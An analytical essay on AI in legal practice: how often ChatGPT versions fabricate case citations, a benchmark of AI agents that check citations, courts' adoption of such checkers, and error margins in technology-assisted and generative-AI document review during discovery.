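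The Minnesota trial suggests the opposite, but it covered only one set of assignments, and its students had completed at least a year of law school. They may have had the skills to learn from an AI summary that a beginner would just copy. Schwarcz himself is wary of letting first-year students use AI too early, which suggests he does not expect the result to hold for everyone.

The best reply to the worry is that schools and firms can teach reviewing directly. John and colleagues propose that law students should earn marks for finding errors in AI output. Nobody has shown that this produces better reviewers, but it would be easy to test. A teacher who plants the errors knows how many there are, and could measure what share each student finds before and after the course.

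Firms could also have juniors research a question by hand before they look at the tool's answer. The juniors would get practice, and the firm would get a check that does not depend on the AI. Clients used to cover much of the cost of training juniors by paying for their research hours, but few will want to pay for those hours when a tool can produce an answer in minutes. A firm that values the training may have to pay for it itself, and it doesn't yet have data showing what it would lose without it. Getting such data would mean following new lawyers for several years, some researching by hand first and others starting with AI, and regularly testing both groups on drafts with planted errors.

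## A benchmark of automated citation checking

Software could do some of the checking that people skip, since it can open hundreds of cases without fatigue or billable hours. Liu and colleagues, the Princeton researchers who sorted citation errors into five kinds, tested how well it does this by planting known errors in real briefs and asking AI systems to find them. One system found 84% of the errors, but most of its warnings were false alarms.

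### How often ChatGPT invents a citation

The researchers first measured how much there is to check. They collected filings with known hallucinations, worked out prompts that could have produced those filings, and gave the 92 prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each version had been the default in free ChatGPT, which people without lawyers are likely to use. One prompt asked for an objection, with supporting cases, to a recommendation that a plaintiff pay court fees.

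The answers contained more than 8,000 citations. Liu and colleagues looked them up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database run by the Free Law Project. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference number belonged to different cases. GPT-3.5 fabricated about 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

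The rise is probably not due to chance (p = 0.001). But comparing GPT-5.1 with the best earlier version makes the rise look as large as possible, and GPT-5.1 still did much better than GPT-3.5. The test also leaves out later models released in 2026. On the other hand, the rates exclude misquotations and misstated holdings, so the full share of bad citations must be higher.

A low fabrication rate per citation can mean a high rate per document, as with the claims and answers in the Luxembourg test. If each citation has a probability *p* of being fabricated, a draft with 20 citations contains at least one fabrication with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^20. This probability is 22% at the GPT-4o rate and 74% at the GPT-5.1 rate.

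The formula assumes that one false citation in a draft doesn't make another more likely. But false citations probably cluster, because a model asked about a point with little authority may invent several cases at once, so fewer drafts would contain any. In the extreme case, where every citation in a bad draft is false, only 6.57% of GPT-5.1's drafts would contain false citations. The true figure should lie between that and 74%.

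Newer models also put more citations in each document. At GPT-4o's fabrication rate, going from 20 citations to 40 raises the chance of at least one fabrication from 22% to 39%. Newer models also cite less famous cases. Other decisions had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's answers more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 for GPT-4o. A reader is less likely to know such a case and more likely to have to look it up.

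### How the checking agent works

Liu and colleagues built the test from 1,000 excerpts of 245 briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of the excerpts. They added 300 statements by older language models about what particular cases had decided. They checked these statements by hand against Westlaw and found only 42 correct. The 1,300 texts contain 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them false.

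Some planted errors are easier to find than real ones. The researchers created fake cases by citing series of law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". Chatbots usually invent cases in real series, which are harder to rule out. The misquotations may be harder to find than real ones, because the researchers changed only a word or two, for example from "carve-outs" to "exclusions", while a lawyer's chatbot is more likely to invent a whole sentence.

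The checker is an AI agent, a language model that chooses each action after receiving the result of the previous one. It starts by listing each citation in the excerpt, with any quotation and legal claim attached to it, and marks each item as correct, hallucinated or pending. It looks up each citation in CourtListener, and if that fails, it searches by case name and then on the open web. Once it finds the decision, it searches the text for the quoted words, reads the passages that should support the claim and compares the cited page number with any page markers. It updates the list after every action and stops when it finishes or has used 30 steps.

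The model is instructed to pick the action with the highest expected information gain, a statistical measure of how much a result should reduce its uncertainty about which citations are false. The model estimates this by judgment instead of calculating it.

In one excerpt, the agent searched CourtListener for *Walters v. Benedict College*, a real decision cited by its Westlaw number, and found nothing. It then searched the web, found another federal court document that cited the case, and correctly accepted the case as real. This is a sensible way around a gap in the database, but it could also lead the agent to accept an invented case that a judge had already cited, like *Cousins* in the Mississippi order.

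### What the agents found

The researchers held back 390 of the texts for the final test. They ran their agent with five language models and tested Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, with the Opus 4.8 model. The table gives the results for three of these six systems.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent cases found | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
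| Mismatched names found | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong pages found | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Misquotations found | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misstated holdings found | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% |
| F1 score | 55.0% | 68.8% | 27.0% |

The paper gives a 14-point margin of error for Claude Code's 3.6%, which looks like a mistake for a rate so close to zero. The 3.6% itself is plausible, because Claude Code's overall recall is possible only if it found very few of the wrong pages.

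The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high. The paper's abstract highlights GPT-5's F1 of 55.0%, while its conclusion gives the best model's F1 as 68.8%, which is Claude Code's score. Both figures are correct, but the best recall and the best F1 belong to different systems, so they can't be combined to describe one system's performance.

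An earlier summary by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, reports that GPT-5's recall was 82.8% overall but only 18.2% for wrong pages. Recall for wrong pages later rose to 52.8%, possibly because the agent's instructions in the paper explain how to read page markers.

F1 is a poor guide to which checker to buy, because it gives precision and recall equal weight. A lawyer about to file a brief could lose the client's case by missing a fabrication, but can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, so GPT-5's higher recall may be worth the extra warnings. A court that screens thousands of filings would spend more time on false alarms, so it has more reason to prefer Claude Code.

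The GPT-5 agent took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, or between four and five per citation. At that rate, it would need about 250 steps for a brief with 58 citations, like the one in Chicago. It often repeated a search that had already failed, and it reached the 30-step limit on almost 30% of the excerpts. It missed 49 errors, about 18 because it ran out of steps and 15 because of failures such as stopping early or giving its answer in the wrong format. A higher step limit would therefore help, but the researchers expect both problems to get worse in long documents, and the longest brief they collected had more than 1,000 citations.

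The study did not test lawyers on the same excerpts, so it doesn't show whether the agents check better or worse than a junior associate. Even so, a checker with these results could remove many of the worst errors. If it caught 90% of fabrications and the lawyer acted on every warning, the chance of at least one fabrication in GPT-5.1's 20-citation draft would fall from 74% to about 12%.

### Why most warnings would be false alarms

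About six in ten of GPT-5's warnings were false, even though almost a quarter of the citations in the benchmark were bad. Few real briefs have that high a share of bad citations. When bad citations are rarer, a larger share of the warnings are false, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct citations to flag by mistake.

The precision of a checker depends on its recall *r*, the share of correct citations it flags by mistake *f*, and the share of citations that are false *b*:

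precision = *r* × *b* ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The benchmark's error rate, *b*, is 1,107 ÷ 4,499, or 24.6%. The published precision and recall give an *f* of about 40% for the GPT-5 agent and 6.4% for Claude Code. These are rough estimates because the agents could flag a citation, its quotation and its legal claim separately. The next table applies them to 10,000 citations, first with the benchmark's error rate and then with the two ChatGPT fabrication rates.

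| Share of citations that are false | GPT-5: errors found | GPT-5: false alarms | GPT-5: precision | Claude Code: errors found | Claude Code: false alarms | Claude Code: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6% | 2,076 | 3,013 | 41% | 1,545 | 485 | 76% |
| 6.57% | 555 | 3,734 | 13% | 413 | 601 | 41% |
| 1.23% | 104 | 3,947 | 3% | 77 | 636 | 11% |

At the lowest error rate, 97% of GPT-5's warnings and 89% of Claude Code's would be wrong. These shares are higher than before because the briefs contain fewer errors, while the checkers' accuracy is unchanged. With real fabrications, slightly more of the warnings might be correct, since both agents find fabricated cases more often than other errors.

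A checker is still useful despite its false alarms. If looking up a citation takes two minutes, checking all 10,000 by hand would take 333 hours. Following up every warning would take about 135 hours with GPT-5 and 24 with Claude Code. But GPT-5 would miss 19 of the 123 false citations, and Claude Code would miss 46.

The saving depends on someone checking every warning. A clerk who has followed up 30 warnings in a row without finding an error may well skip the next one. If she followed up every warning from Claude Code but only half of those from GPT-5, she would find 63% of the errors with Claude Code and 42% with GPT-5, even though GPT-5 has the higher recall. These follow-up rates are guesses, because the Princeton study did not observe anyone using the warnings.

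A second study, *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), measured false alarms directly. Verma gave 14 model configurations a passage and the text of the case or page it cited, and asked whether the citation supported the point. On legal briefs, the models wrongly rejected between 5% and 52% of the valid citations. GPT-5 rejected 14%, well below the 40% estimated for the Princeton agent, perhaps because Verma's models did not have to find the text and gave only one answer per citation.

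Verma also found that models told to check the cited page more strictly caught more errors but raised more false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest false alarm rate on briefs, at 5%, but caught 54% of the wrong pages, the second-lowest share. GPT-4o caught 80% of the wrong pages but rejected half of the valid citations. The trade-off is not fixed, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than GPT-4o on both measures, catching 83% with 12% false alarms.

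Checkers could also state more clearly when they can't determine whether a citation is real. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of citations in AI-generated text, labels a legal citation "unverifiable" rather than "fabricated" if CourtListener has no match. Of its 40,840 citations, most of them probably academic, 35% were unverifiable. The label avoids a false accusation, but someone still has to look those citations up elsewhere. A clerk could start with the citations that a checker has disproved, such as those whose reference number belongs to another case.

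### Errors in briefs from before ChatGPT

Some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms were correct. Liu and colleagues examined them and found 17 slips in the original briefs, which lawyers had written between 2012 and 2021. One brief gave a volume number as 216 instead of 276. Others misspelled well-known cases, citing "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe* and "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin*.

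One entry on the list is doubtful. A brief is listed as quoting the words "so theoretical and broad" where the decision has "so abstract and sweeping". People rarely make that kind of typing mistake, and it looks very much like one of the synonyms the researchers planted.

Seventeen errors in about 4,200 citations is 0.4%. The true rate must be higher, since the researchers could find only errors that the agent had flagged. Most of the 17 errors do little harm because a reader can still find the case. The researchers also could not find three other citations on Westlaw, but they were not confident that the cases did not exist.

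Lawyers made more serious errors before AI too. A Puerto Rico case from 2009 involved a made-up citation, according to the Princeton paper, and Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, recalls in Law360 Pulse that lawyers often cited cases to her that did not support their arguments. Still, tolerating misspelled names is a weak reason to tolerate invented cases, because a reader can usually find the real decision despite a misspelling.

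### Who can look up a case

Court decisions are public in the United States, but no free service has all of them. The federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and commercial databases charge up to $100 per search. In the briefs the Princeton researchers collected, CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of 27,949 distinct citations, or about 10%. Most of the unmatched citations used Westlaw or Lexis numbers.

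Weaker models tended to treat a citation missing from CourtListener as fake. Of the 132 correct citations in the test that CourtListener could not match, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. Liu and colleagues say this explains a substantial share of the weaker models' false alarms, but the share appears to be smaller. Gemini flagged only 87 of these citations, while its precision and recall imply roughly 1,000 false alarms in total.

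Free copies of a decision also often leave out page numbers, which come from the commercial publishers' printed volumes. About a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. In their earlier summary, Liu and colleagues attributed GPT-5's poor results on wrong pages to this lack of access, not to the model's ability.

Verma's results suggest that better access to the cited text would help but would not be enough. His models were given the text of the cited page and still caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page that discussed the right topic even if it did not support the point. Some of these misses may not be real errors, because a neighbouring page can support the same claim. Three legal analysts who judged a small sample agreed with the expected answers 84% to 88% of the time.

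The gap matters most for people without lawyers. Suppose someone looks up each of a chatbot's citations in CourtListener, which finds 90% of real cases and none of the invented ones. About 41% of the citations it fails to find would be fabricated at GPT-5.1's fabrication rate, and about 11% at GPT-4o's lowest rate. A lawyer with Westlaw can usually find out within minutes whether a missing case is real, while an unrepresented litigant has to drop the citation, visit a law library or risk citing a fabricated case.

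A litigant in a rural county may have a better excuse than Feldman, who knew of a library with Westlaw and Lexis. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that one unrepresented litigant in New York blamed his false citations on a lack of access to specialised legal resources, and that judges there have not imposed big fines on non-lawyers. The rules in Connecticut's state courts are stricter, at least as written. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that both lawyers and unrepresented litigants must independently verify AI-generated citations or risk losing the case.

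Applying the same duty to everyone is fair to opponents, because a false citation harms them equally whoever files it. It would be fairer still if everyone could check citations. The non-profit CanLII gives free access to judgments from all Canadian courts, and one tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But CanLII does not allow automated agents, so a free automated checker can't use it.

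Paid access solves part of the problem. According to LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025), the software company Clearbrief has matched Westlaw's reference numbers to the Lexis, Fastcase and vLex databases, and users can upload cases that its software can't display. This helps law firms that subscribe, but could widen the gap between them and litigants who have only free tools. The gap is narrowest for the worst errors, because a free search still finds most real cases.

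### Checkers in court

As of late November 2026, no court appears to have announced that it routinely runs filings through an automated citation checker, though companies are trying to sell courts these tools. In March, BriefCatch (2026) offered its RealityCheck tool to the federal and state courts that already use its writing software. Its chief executive said that lawyers' calculations would change "once courts are running filed briefs through RealityCheck", which suggests that courts were not yet doing so. eCourtDate's *AI Detection* advertises a similar screening service but doesn't name a court that uses it.

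BriefCatch says its tool found every error that the Fifth Circuit listed in Hersh's brief in *Fletcher*, plus seven more. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The company chose one brief already known to be full of errors, and it did not report how many correct citations the tool wrongly flagged. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the seven extra errors.

Master's students at Georgia Tech have built a free alternative with funding from IBM. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reports that the students tested it on 26 real filings with false citations and that it takes about eight minutes per document. The announcement describes the tool as accurate but includes no recall or precision figures. The students released their test data, so others can measure both.

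Courts have been quicker to try AI for other work. In Los Angeles, about six civil judges began testing a tool called Learned Hand in February, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). The tool summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings, which someone then needs to check. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, quotes a San Diego judge as saying that several colleagues had given up on AI tools because of inaccurate output.

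Courts could also use a checker on their own decisions. Mach (2026), in *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*, reports that an outside group found inaccurate citations in the rulings of Canada's Federal Court, and that the court's chief justice promised to review them. Such citations are not necessarily AI errors, as the mistakes in the old briefs show. But a court that screened its drafts could correct errors before its decisions took effect, without having to accuse anyone.

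Walter (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could*, proposes that filers submit the cases they cite and that software review them on arrival. This would make it hard to cite a case that nobody had opened, and the software would not need its own database. But the lawyers in *Mata* submitted text that ChatGPT had generated for the invented cases, so the court would still need to compare the copies with official records. Litigants without a subscription would also struggle to supply a decision behind a paywall, unless the court provided it.

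Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Colorado and nearby states, now requires human review of every filing that uses AI. Under this rule, an automated checker can still run first, and a person can then open the cases, starting with the ones it flagged. A lawyer who opened only the flagged cases would miss whatever the software missed, which for the GPT-5 agent was about one planted error in six.

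Before buying a citation checker, a court could test it on old filings. It would need some with known errors, to measure recall, and many more with none, to estimate how many false alarms its clerks would face on an ordinary day.

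## Document review in discovery: a margin of error set in numbers

Litigators already run tests like this on their own searches in discovery, where software has done much of the document review for more than a decade. The parties sometimes write the percentage of error they will tolerate into a court order.

### How technology-assisted review works

In technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers label a sample of the documents as relevant or irrelevant. A program called a classifier learns from those labels and ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant. Reviewers start at the top, and in a version called continuous active learning, the program updates the ranking as they work. Relevant documents become rarer further down, and the team stops when it estimates that it has reached a target, such as finding 80% of the relevant documents (80% recall). Somebody then reads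 a random sample of the unread documents to estimate elusion, the share of them that are relevant.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) write in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that most rules for deciding when to stop such reviews lack valid statistical guarantees. For example, a team that estimates recall every day and stops the first time the estimate reaches 80% will sometimes stop because of a lucky estimate. Reading on to be safe is expensive, because by then reviewers open many irrelevant documents for each relevant one. Lewis and colleagues found that spending more on sampling to stop closer to the target lowers the total cost in almost all scenarios.

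### How courts came to accept it

Before TAR, lawyers searched with keywords and overestimated how well it worked. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), Blair and Maron tested a system that held roughly 350,000 pages of text. It retrieved less than 20% of the relevant documents, although the lawyers using it believed they had found far more. Their confidence is understandable, because precision averaged about 75% (Salton, 1986), so most of what they opened was relevant, and a list of search results doesn't show what the search missed.

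Having people read everything doesn't solve the problem. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, used data from a 2009 research exercise in which teams searched a large collection of emails. They compared two teams that used technology-assisted review (TAR) with law students and professional reviewers, using samples those reviewers had assessed to estimate their results on the whole collection. The TAR teams did better on average, and people had to read only 1.9% of the documents. JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case* reports that most of the human reviewers' misses were plain mistakes, and only 4% of the documents they missed were arguable cases.

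One of the two teams came from Cormack's own university, and two teams can't represent everyone who uses TAR. The study is good evidence that TAR can beat exhaustive human reading, but not that it usually does.

People also disagree about which documents are relevant. Grossman and Cormack measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents that two reviewers both mark relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does. In an earlier experiment by Ellen Voorhees, pairs of assessors had overlaps of 42% to 49%. She concluded that 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper limit for a search system, because people agree with one another only that well.

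In 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in Manhattan, became the first judge to approve technology-assisted review (TAR), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations* quotes him as saying the goal was higher recall and precision than another method would give, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, he called it "black letter law" that courts will let a party use TAR if it wants to.

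Those rulings did not say how good a review had to be. The most detailed answer came in January 2018, in a lawsuit over competition in the chicken industry. The protocol in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) was the work of Maura Grossman, whom the court had appointed as special master. After a TAR review, the party handing over documents had to draw three random samples:

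- 500 documents that the review had found relevant
- 500 that a human reviewer had rejected
- 2,000 that the software had excluded, so that nobody had read them

A lawyer who knew the case then reviewed all 3,000 documents without being told which group each came from or how anyone had labelled it. The other side received the results and a copy of any relevant, non-privileged document that the earlier review had missed.

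The order described estimated recall of 70% to 80% as "consistent with, but not the sole indicator of" an adequate review. A lower figure could be acceptable if the missed documents were duplicates or trivial, and a higher one could be inadequate if they were new and important. A party that relied entirely on human reviewers had to pass the same kind of test, including a sample of 2,500 documents the reviewers had rejected. That seems right, since careful reviewers also miss documents, and a sample is needed to estimate how many.

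### Reasonable inquiry and privileged documents

The legal standard behind these numbers is reasonableness. Under Rule 26(g) of the federal civil rules, a lawyer who signs a discovery response certifies that it follows a reasonable inquiry. The rules also require discovery to be proportionate, which means weighing its cost against the amount at stake, the parties' resources and how much the documents would help. Rule 37, however, treats an incomplete response as a failure to respond. A party that reaches 80% recall may not simply withhold the remaining 20%. If its lawyers know about a relevant document that isn't privileged, they must hand it over regardless of the recall rate.

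Lawyers can also hand over too much. Privileged documents, such as confidential legal advice to a client, are exempt from discovery, and a party that discloses one may lose that protection. Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence preserves the privilege after an accidental disclosure if the party took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. The party can then demand the document back. Under Rule 502(d), a judge can go further and order that disclosure in the case won't waive the privilege.

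This makes some errors reversible, but no order can make the opponent forget advice they have already read. Carelessness can also count against a party where no such order exists. Grossman and Cormack cite a 2010 case in which a party handed over more than 30% too many documents, and the court counted that in favour of finding a waiver. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) therefore treats human review of an AI tool's privilege decisions as part of the supervising lawyer's responsibility.

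### A worked example

Suppose a company has collected 1,000,000 documents. Its reviewers read the 100,000 that the software ranked highest and found 80,000 of them relevant. They set the other 900,000 aside, and a random sample of 2,400 from that group contains 24 relevant documents. The company can estimate recall as follows:

1. Elusion is 24 ÷ 2,400 = 1%.
2. The number of missed documents is about 1% × 900,000 = 9,000.
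3. Recall is 80,000 ÷ (80,000 + 9,000) = 89.9%, or about 90%.
4. The standard error of the elusion estimate is √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 2,400) = 0.203 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 0.4 points, so elusion is probably between 0.6% and 1.4%.
5. Those limits correspond to roughly 5,400 and 12,600 missed documents. Recall is then between 80,000 ÷ 92,600 = 86% and 80,000 ÷ 85,400 = 94%.

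To find the missing 9,000 relevant documents, reviewers would have to read the other 900,000, or 100 for each relevant one. At 40 documents an hour, that would take 22,500 hours. This is the calculation behind proportionality, and a judge would need a strong reason to order the extra work.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers labelled the first 100,000 documents correctly. If they wrongly rejected 5,000 relevant ones, recall would fall to 80,000 ÷ 94,000, or 85%. The elusion sample would not detect these errors, because that sample comes only from the 900,000 documents that nobody read. The *Broiler Chicken* protocol avoids this gap by also sampling the documents that people rejected.

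Elusion can also be low when recall is poor. If the company had found only 3,000 relevant documents, 1% elusion would still mean 9,000 missed, but recall would be 25%. This matters because parties sometimes agree on an elusion limit. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes the order in *James v. Cerebras*, a California case in which the parties expect elusion of no more than 3%. In the original example, 3% would mean 27,000 missed documents and recall of 75%, which is within the *Broiler Chicken* range. But in the email searches that Grossman and Cormack studied in 2011, only 0.3% to 1.5% of the documents were relevant, so a party that handed over nothing would have passed a 3% elusion test on every search.

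Parties also argue about how large the sample should be. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), according to the law firm Sidley, they disagreed about this and about whether to measure recall or elusion. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a margin of two points, and the defendants wanted 95% confidence with a margin of five. Under the standard formula, the plaintiffs' terms require about 3,400 documents and the defendants' about 385. The *Cerebras* parties chose 95% confidence with a margin of two points, which requires about 2,400, as in the example.

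That margin applies to elusion, and the uncertainty about recall can be much larger. In the example, 0.4 points of uncertainty about elusion became about four points for recall. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) points out that estimating recall directly from a single sample of the whole collection takes more reading as relevant documents become rarer. A five-point margin with 95% confidence requires about 385 relevant documents in the sample. If one document in 100 is relevant, someone has to read about 38,500 to find that many.

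### Language models as reviewers

A large language model can review documents without labelled examples. Lawyers write a prompt that describes the case and what counts as relevant, and the model outputs a label and an explanation for each document. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested a leading tool of this kind, Relativity's aiR for Review, on 1,600 documents from a real legal matter (*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*). The tool reached 89% recall and 85% precision, but was less consistent at sorting documents by issue.

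In June 2026, Keeling and others at the law firm Redgrave published a harder test. They used 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid industry and counted a document as relevant only if it concerned whether the company had followed US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. They compared aiR with 24 human reviewers who used Relativity's older active learning software. An expert who didn't know the results labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant.

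| | aiR | Active learning with 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (95% interval) | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) |
| Precision (95% interval) | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |
| Relevant documents found in the sample | 64 | 47 |
| Irrelevant documents selected in the sample | 160 | 73 |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

In the sample, aiR found 17 more relevant documents than the reviewers did, but it also selected 87 more irrelevant ones, which the other side's lawyers would have to read. These counts are calculated from the published percentages.

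In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) argue that the headline recall figures are not comparable. The human team counted a document as relevant only if the software picked it and a junior reviewer agreed, whereas nobody could veto aiR's choices. The junior reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no software could have reached 88% recall if they had the final say. When Cormack and Grossman gave the reviewers a veto over both tools, recall was 59.5% for aiR and 64% for active learning, compared with 88% for aiR and 97.2% for active learning without any veto.

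Their point about the veto is convincing, but the 97.2% makes the older software look better than it was. The software sent the reviewers 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection, and Cormack and Grossman accept that using it this way would probably cost too much. Their own system, S-CAL, is a better comparison. It roughly matched aiR after learning from 2,000 labelled documents, and it runs on ordinary computers. They designed the method, so they have an interest in that result, although Redgrave did share its data with them.

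The most useful result for judging AI review may be how often each reviewer agreed with the expert. Overlap was 32% for the junior reviewers and 42% for aiR on its stricter setting, but 28% on the looser setting that produced the 88% recall. On this evidence, the model's judgment is roughly as good as that of the people it would replace, and using it takes far less human time. The total cost is less clear, because Relativity would not tell Cormack and Grossman the price of exceeding a subscription's allowance.

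Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* points out that the human team's own quality check, a sample of the documents it had set aside, put its recall at 100% when the true figure was 64%. A court that saw only this check would have believed the team had found every relevant document. Reviewers had wrongly rejected relevant documents, and the software then learned from those mistakes. The worked example has the same weakness on a much smaller scale.

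The expert wasn't a perfect standard either. When the researchers showed him aiR's reasons for selecting documents that he had called irrelevant, he changed his mind on ten of 151 and moved six more to borderline. Cameron says this was automation bias. He may be right, but he notes that no second expert checked the changes, so the AI may have found relevant documents that the first expert missed. Settling this would require another expert and a test of whether the AI's reasons could also lead people to reverse correct decisions.

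Generalising from one set of documents and one set of prompts would be risky. The opioid litigation had so much press coverage that these documents may have been easier for the model to interpret than those in an ordinary dispute. The test also covered only yes-or-no decisions. Lawyers can use a sample to estimate how many relevant documents a tool missed, but as Cameron argues, there is no similar answer key for a chronology or a summary of the evidence, which they can often produce with the same software.

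### Disputes over prompts and error rates

Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026) said that no authority had declared it reasonable to let generative AI decide which documents are relevant. On 1 July, a California federal court accepted the practice in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this the first federal decision to do so. The plaintiffs say that LinkedIn monopolised professional networking and overcharged its premium subscribers. LinkedIn used 25 sets of search terms to select 204,444 documents, then let aiR, a generative AI tool, make the final decisions on relevance while people checked samples.

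*Schulte* is weaker support for AI review than it may seem, because the plaintiffs never objected to aiR making those decisions. They asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to order LinkedIn not to filter the documents with search terms first, to run aiR on all the files of 19 employees, and to disclose elusion and error rates. She refused all three requests. The files of two employees alone came to about 800 gigabytes, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the search terms were too narrow. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her statement that courts disfavour "discovery on discovery" (inquiries into how a party searched) without evidence of a specific deficiency.

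It is reasonable to stop parties from investigating each other's searches on mere suspicion, but elusion is one of the main ways to find a deficiency. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only the party holding the documents can measure it. The plaintiffs would have to find a gap in what they received, such as a missing attachment, before they could see the elusion figure, which is meant to reveal such gaps.

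Filtering with search terms also inflates any recall figure calculated afterwards. If the terms capture 70% of the relevant documents and the AI finds 90% of those, the company could report 90% recall despite having found only 63% of the relevant documents in its files. Beeler did order the parties to discuss the search terms, which may matter more than anything aiR does afterwards.

A day after *Schulte*, another judge in the same district was more willing to allow scrutiny of a review. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in *FTC v. Uber* he ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant. The case involved TAR, but a similar order could help an opponent test a language model's review.

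The *Cerebras* parties went further and agreed to disclose every prompt, and any later change within three business days. Many lawyers would resist this because a prompt can reveal how they see the case, which the law generally protects as attorney work product. Berman and colleagues recommend labelling prompts as work product, but note that courts have yet to decide whether the protection applies to prompts for document review.

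Courts may treat prompts by expert witnesses differently. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, a historian used an AI tool to select documents from those Shell and its co-defendants had handed over. In May 2026 a federal court in Connecticut ordered her side to disclose the prompts as part of her method, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026). Mayer Brown (2026) reported in June that the order was on hold while the court considered an objection.

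There is a good argument for disclosing at least the prompt's definition of relevance. If lawyers define it too narrowly, the AI will reject documents it should have found, and the same lawyers will probably reject them again when they check the elusion sample. An opponent who saw the definition could object before the review began. Showing the opponent a random sample of rejected documents, as in *Uber*, can also expose the problem and probably reveals less strategy, but it lets the other side read documents that may be private and irrelevant to the case.

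### Whether the same margin could apply to citations

The worked example helps explain why courts tolerate missed documents but not invented cases. The other side still receives 80,000 relevant documents, and many of the 9,000 missing ones probably repeat what those contain. The parties can also agree on a limit for missed documents before the review starts, and use a sample to estimate how many were missed.

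A single false citation can do damage if it supports a central argument, as *Mack v. Anderson* did. An estimate of how many citations are false is of little use to the judge, who needs to know which ones are. The two sides can't sensibly agree in advance to accept some invented cases, because the judge also relies on the citations, and later courts may too.

The strongest objection to this contrast is that one missing document can also decide a case. An email in which an engineer warns of a defect may be worth more than the other 80,000 documents together. If that email is among the 900,000 documents set aside, a random sample of 2,400 has about one chance in 375 of including it. Extra copies of the email offer limited protection, because a classifier tends to give the same text the same score. Misses are also not necessarily random, because people often avoid plain words in emails they would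 rather nobody read, which makes those emails harder to find.

The *Broiler Chicken* protocol partly answers this by making the importance of the missed documents count, but only those that turn up in the sample can be assessed. Witnesses and other companies' files may lead the opponent to the rest. If they don't, the opponent will never know what was missing. In that respect a missed document is worse than a false citation, which anyone with a legal database can discover.

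The better justification for the tolerance in discovery is therefore that nobody has an affordable way to find every relevant document, and that people who read everything would miss some too. Courts can't justify it by saying that missed documents are harmless. Finding the last 9,000 documents in the example would take 22,500 hours, while opening all 58 citations in the Chicago brief would have taken less than ten hours.

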